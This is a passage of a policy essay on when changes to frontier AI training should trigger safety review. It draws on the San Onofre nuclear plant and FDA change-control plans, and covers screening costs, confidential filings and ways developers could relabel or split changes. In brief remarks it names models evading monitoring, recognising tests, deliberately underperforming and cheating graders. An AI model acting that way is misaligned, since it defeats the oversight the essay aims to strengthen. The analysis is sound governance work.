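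Screening can go wrong even when the engineering is well understood. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant, starting in 2009 and 2010, without asking for a licence amendment. In January 2012 a small radiation leak led to the discovery of unusual damage to hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators, KPBS reports, and the plant never reopened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) blamed vibration caused by changes to the design, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

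After questions from Congress and public interest groups, the NRC Office of the Inspector General examined whether Edison should have sought permission. A former NRC official told investigators that it should have, and that the NRC would not have approved the design. The NRC had inspected the replacement in 2009 and accepted that no amendment was necessary. The inspector general found "no assurance" that this was correct, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A full review might still have missed the flaw, but nobody carried one out because of Edison's answer at the screening stage.

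### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different method for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new filing for any change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code has let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without filing again.

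The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes each change, sets out how it will develop and test the change, with pass marks fixed beforehand, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes singly and together. The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these parts. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, its device may be classed as "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order.

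The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the latest modified one. If it tested only against the latest, ten updates could each lose one percentage point of accuracy and look acceptable, while the device became ten points less accurate overall. The law also limits this drift between products. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one, but the older one can't be a version changed under a plan unless the FDA has since cleared that version in a new filing.

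A frontier developer could write a similar plan. The developer might get advance approval for more RL with the same graders and tasks of the same length, provided the new model still stopped at access controls in 99% of trials. A new kind of reward would fall outside the plan and need a full review. The FDA also requests a reason for each planned change of architecture, so its reviewers consider the method as well as the test results.

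One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows where the approach would be hard to apply. A manufacturer retrains software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The new version is no more sensitive and gives just as many false alarms, but it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan did not cover it, so the manufacturer has to make a new filing.

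In that example, the manufacturer noticed the new ability and wanted to sell it. A frontier developer has no such reason to announce that its model has become better at evading monitoring, and it may not know that this has happened. A patient monitor also has one intended use, with outcomes that doctors can check, whereas people use a frontier model for thousands of purposes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, but an AI developer can seldom say months ahead which rewards it will want to use in training. Keeping test data separate from training data, as the agency advises, is also less useful when a model can recognise a test.

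### What screening costs and what it misses

Suppose a developer makes 120 changes to its training in a year, six of them break an assumption in a safety case, and a full review takes one team two weeks. All the numbers in this example are invented. For comparison, the Frontier Model Forum reports that developers can finish automated comparisons between models within days, and that closer tests of a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks.

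Reviewing all 120 changes would take 240 team-weeks, enough to keep five teams busy all year. The reviews would probably also be rushed, the problem that led Anthropic to lengthen the interval between its assessments from three months to six. Suppose instead that a screen flags 20 changes, five of which break an assumption, and misses one other change that does. Reviewing the flagged changes would take 40 team-weeks. Screening all 120 at half a day each would add 60 working days, or 12 team-weeks.

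Three-quarters of the flags are false alarms, but reviewing them takes much less work than reviewing every change. Reviewing the other 100 changes to find the sixth that matters would take another 200 team-weeks, five times the work of finding the first five. A looser screen might be better. If flagging 40 changes caught all six, the reviews would take 80 team-weeks in total.

Missing a change that matters is acceptable if something else is likely to reveal the broken assumption before it leads to serious harm. If the developer reviews all its evidence every six months, a missed change goes unnoticed for three months on average. That delay may be tolerable for a model that answers customers' questions, is closely monitored and can be withdrawn within an hour. It is not tolerable if the model can break into well-defended networks, because a single task gone wrong could do lasting damage, or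 if the missed change weakened the monitoring, because the developer would then be relying on a safeguard that no longer worked as expected.

The developer should therefore not send every change through the same screen. For a model that could cause severe harm, it could review every change to the rewards or to anything the monitors depend on, and use the screen for the rest. This would take more than 40 team-weeks, but far less than 240 if those changes were a small share of the total.

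In practice, the developer would not know that it had missed a broken assumption, and might think the five it found were all of them. Even if it learned the true total, catching five out of six would be weak evidence of how well the screen works. With only six cases, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%.

Reviewing ten of the 100 unflagged changes at random would take 20 team-weeks and have only a 10% chance of finding the missed one. A quicker check is to try the screen on past changes known to have caused trouble, described as they looked at the time. A screen that misses these is clearly not good enough, but one that catches them may still be inadequate, because staff may recognise the famous cases and the next failure may not resemble them.

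Developers design their existing screens to predict jumps in capability. The Frontier Model Forum's criteria include improvements in architecture or algorithms, a minimum amount of compute, plans for a major launch and the kinds of data a model handles. A one-line training penalty for asking questions would not meet any of these criteria. One of the forum's suggestions does help with detecting changes in tendencies. The forum advises looking more closely at unexpectedly low scores, because the test may be faulty or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

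### Who could tell that the training had changed

Anyone with access to a released model can test its capability, at least roughly, but outsiders can seldom tell from its answers how the developer trained it. Developers treat their training methods as trade secrets, with some good reason, because publishing them would help competitors, including less careful ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows the company to redact technical details of its models and training methods from its public Risk Reports. The company acknowledges each redaction and tries to justify it briefly, though often only in very general terms. External reviewers receive a nearly complete report but may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

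If Anthropic adopted a method trigger, the public could not tell when a change had met it. Some insiders could, because at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. If the report described the change, external reviewers could tell too. They may comment on whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any bear on a disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions. But the policy requires such a review only for a heavily redacted report on models past the automated research threshold, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

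One remedy is to let outside assessors work inside the company, as OpenAI has begun to do. They can check what the company says about a change against its code and training data. thezvi notes that if OpenAI declines to confirm something Apollo Research has learned from staff, Apollo can say so publicly, so readers would at least know that something was missing. However, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. Assessors who stay for only a few months also cannot watch for changes made after they leave.

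A company could instead file a full account of its changes with a regulator in confidence. The FDA already reviews whole plans this way and leaves trade secrets out of the public summary. In the EU, developers already describe in their Model Reports how a model's training method differs from that of their other models. A regulator can compare filings from several companies and notice when one company calls a change minor that the others consider major. But the regulator has to read the filings. The operator of the San Onofre nuclear plant submitted six updates to its safety analysis report over ten years, and World Nuclear News reports that NRC staff documented reviews of only two.

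The least intrusive remedy is a public notice that training has changed, without the details. A company might announce that it had changed what a model is rewarded for, that two safety claims had relied on the old rewards, and that it had retested both. This would tell competitors very little. Anthropic already promises something similar for safeguards. If its practice departs from what a Risk Report describes, it will keep track of noteworthy changes and disclose them, usually in the next report. It could extend this promise to changes in training.

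Outsiders could not check whether such notices were true or complete. A developer could make them harder to falsify by publishing a digital fingerprint of each entry in its change log. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the entry's text, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the entry. An auditor could later confirm that the developer had not rewritten its log, but not that it had logged every change.

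Confidential filings look like the best foundation, because the duty to file continues after the assessors leave. Public notices would let outsiders know when to ask questions, and assessors could check a sample of the filings against the training records. Some of this work is procedural and needs little technical judgement, such as checking whether staff logged each change and recorded which claims relied on it. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year.

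### Convenient labels and small steps

A developer in a hurry has a reason to call an inconvenient change minor. Something like this may have happened at the San Onofre nuclear plant. Fairewinds' *San Onofre Steam Generator Failures Could Have Been Prevented*, written by critics of the plant, says Southern California Edison told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2006 that the new steam generators would follow the same design specifications as the old ones. It cites a trade journal's report that Edison admitted this was a strategic decision to avoid a more thorough review. The new generators failed in less than two years, after the old ones had run for 28.

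An AI developer could describe a new reward as a correction to a grader. That label would often be accurate, since developers regularly correct graders to stop models from cheating, so a misleading one is hard to spot. It helps if someone outside the team that wants the change judges whether it affects any safety claims, and has to name the claims they considered. Others can then disprove a specific statement, such as that no claim relies on how often the model asks questions, whereas calling the change "minor" only gives them an opinion to dispute.

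A developer can also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose its rule requires a review when RL tasks become more than 25% longer. If it lengthens them by 20% at a time, no step needs a review, but after 18 steps, two-hour tasks have become 53-hour tasks (2 × 1.2¹⁸ ≈ 53). The developer may do this without intending to evade the rule, because teams often extend training gradually for ordinary reasons.

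The remedy is to measure from the last version that had a full review, as Anthropic's old fourfold rule did. Two 1.2-fold steps make a 1.44-fold increase, so the second step would then need a review. The nuclear rule is weaker here because its baseline includes changes the operator has already made under the rule, so a series of minimal increases in risk could add up.

Developers can also redefine a capability threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a "checkpoint", because it had decided that abilities at that level did not call for stronger safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing but would no longer automatically require those safeguards. The company revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision specified that steady or slowing progress would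 not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

These revisions may all be improvements, since the early thresholds were partly guesses. But the company that must obey a threshold also decides what it means, and outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse. A developer can also stay below a threshold by putting little effort into testing its model.

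A developer can abuse a method trigger by deciding that a change in training is minor. That decision may appear only in an internal log, or nowhere, whereas Anthropic records revisions to its thresholds in a public changelog, so critics can object. On the other hand, method triggers leave people with access to the training code less to argue about. Anyone who can read the grader can see whether it deducts points for asking a question, but deciding whether a model could replace a company's entire research staff takes judgement.
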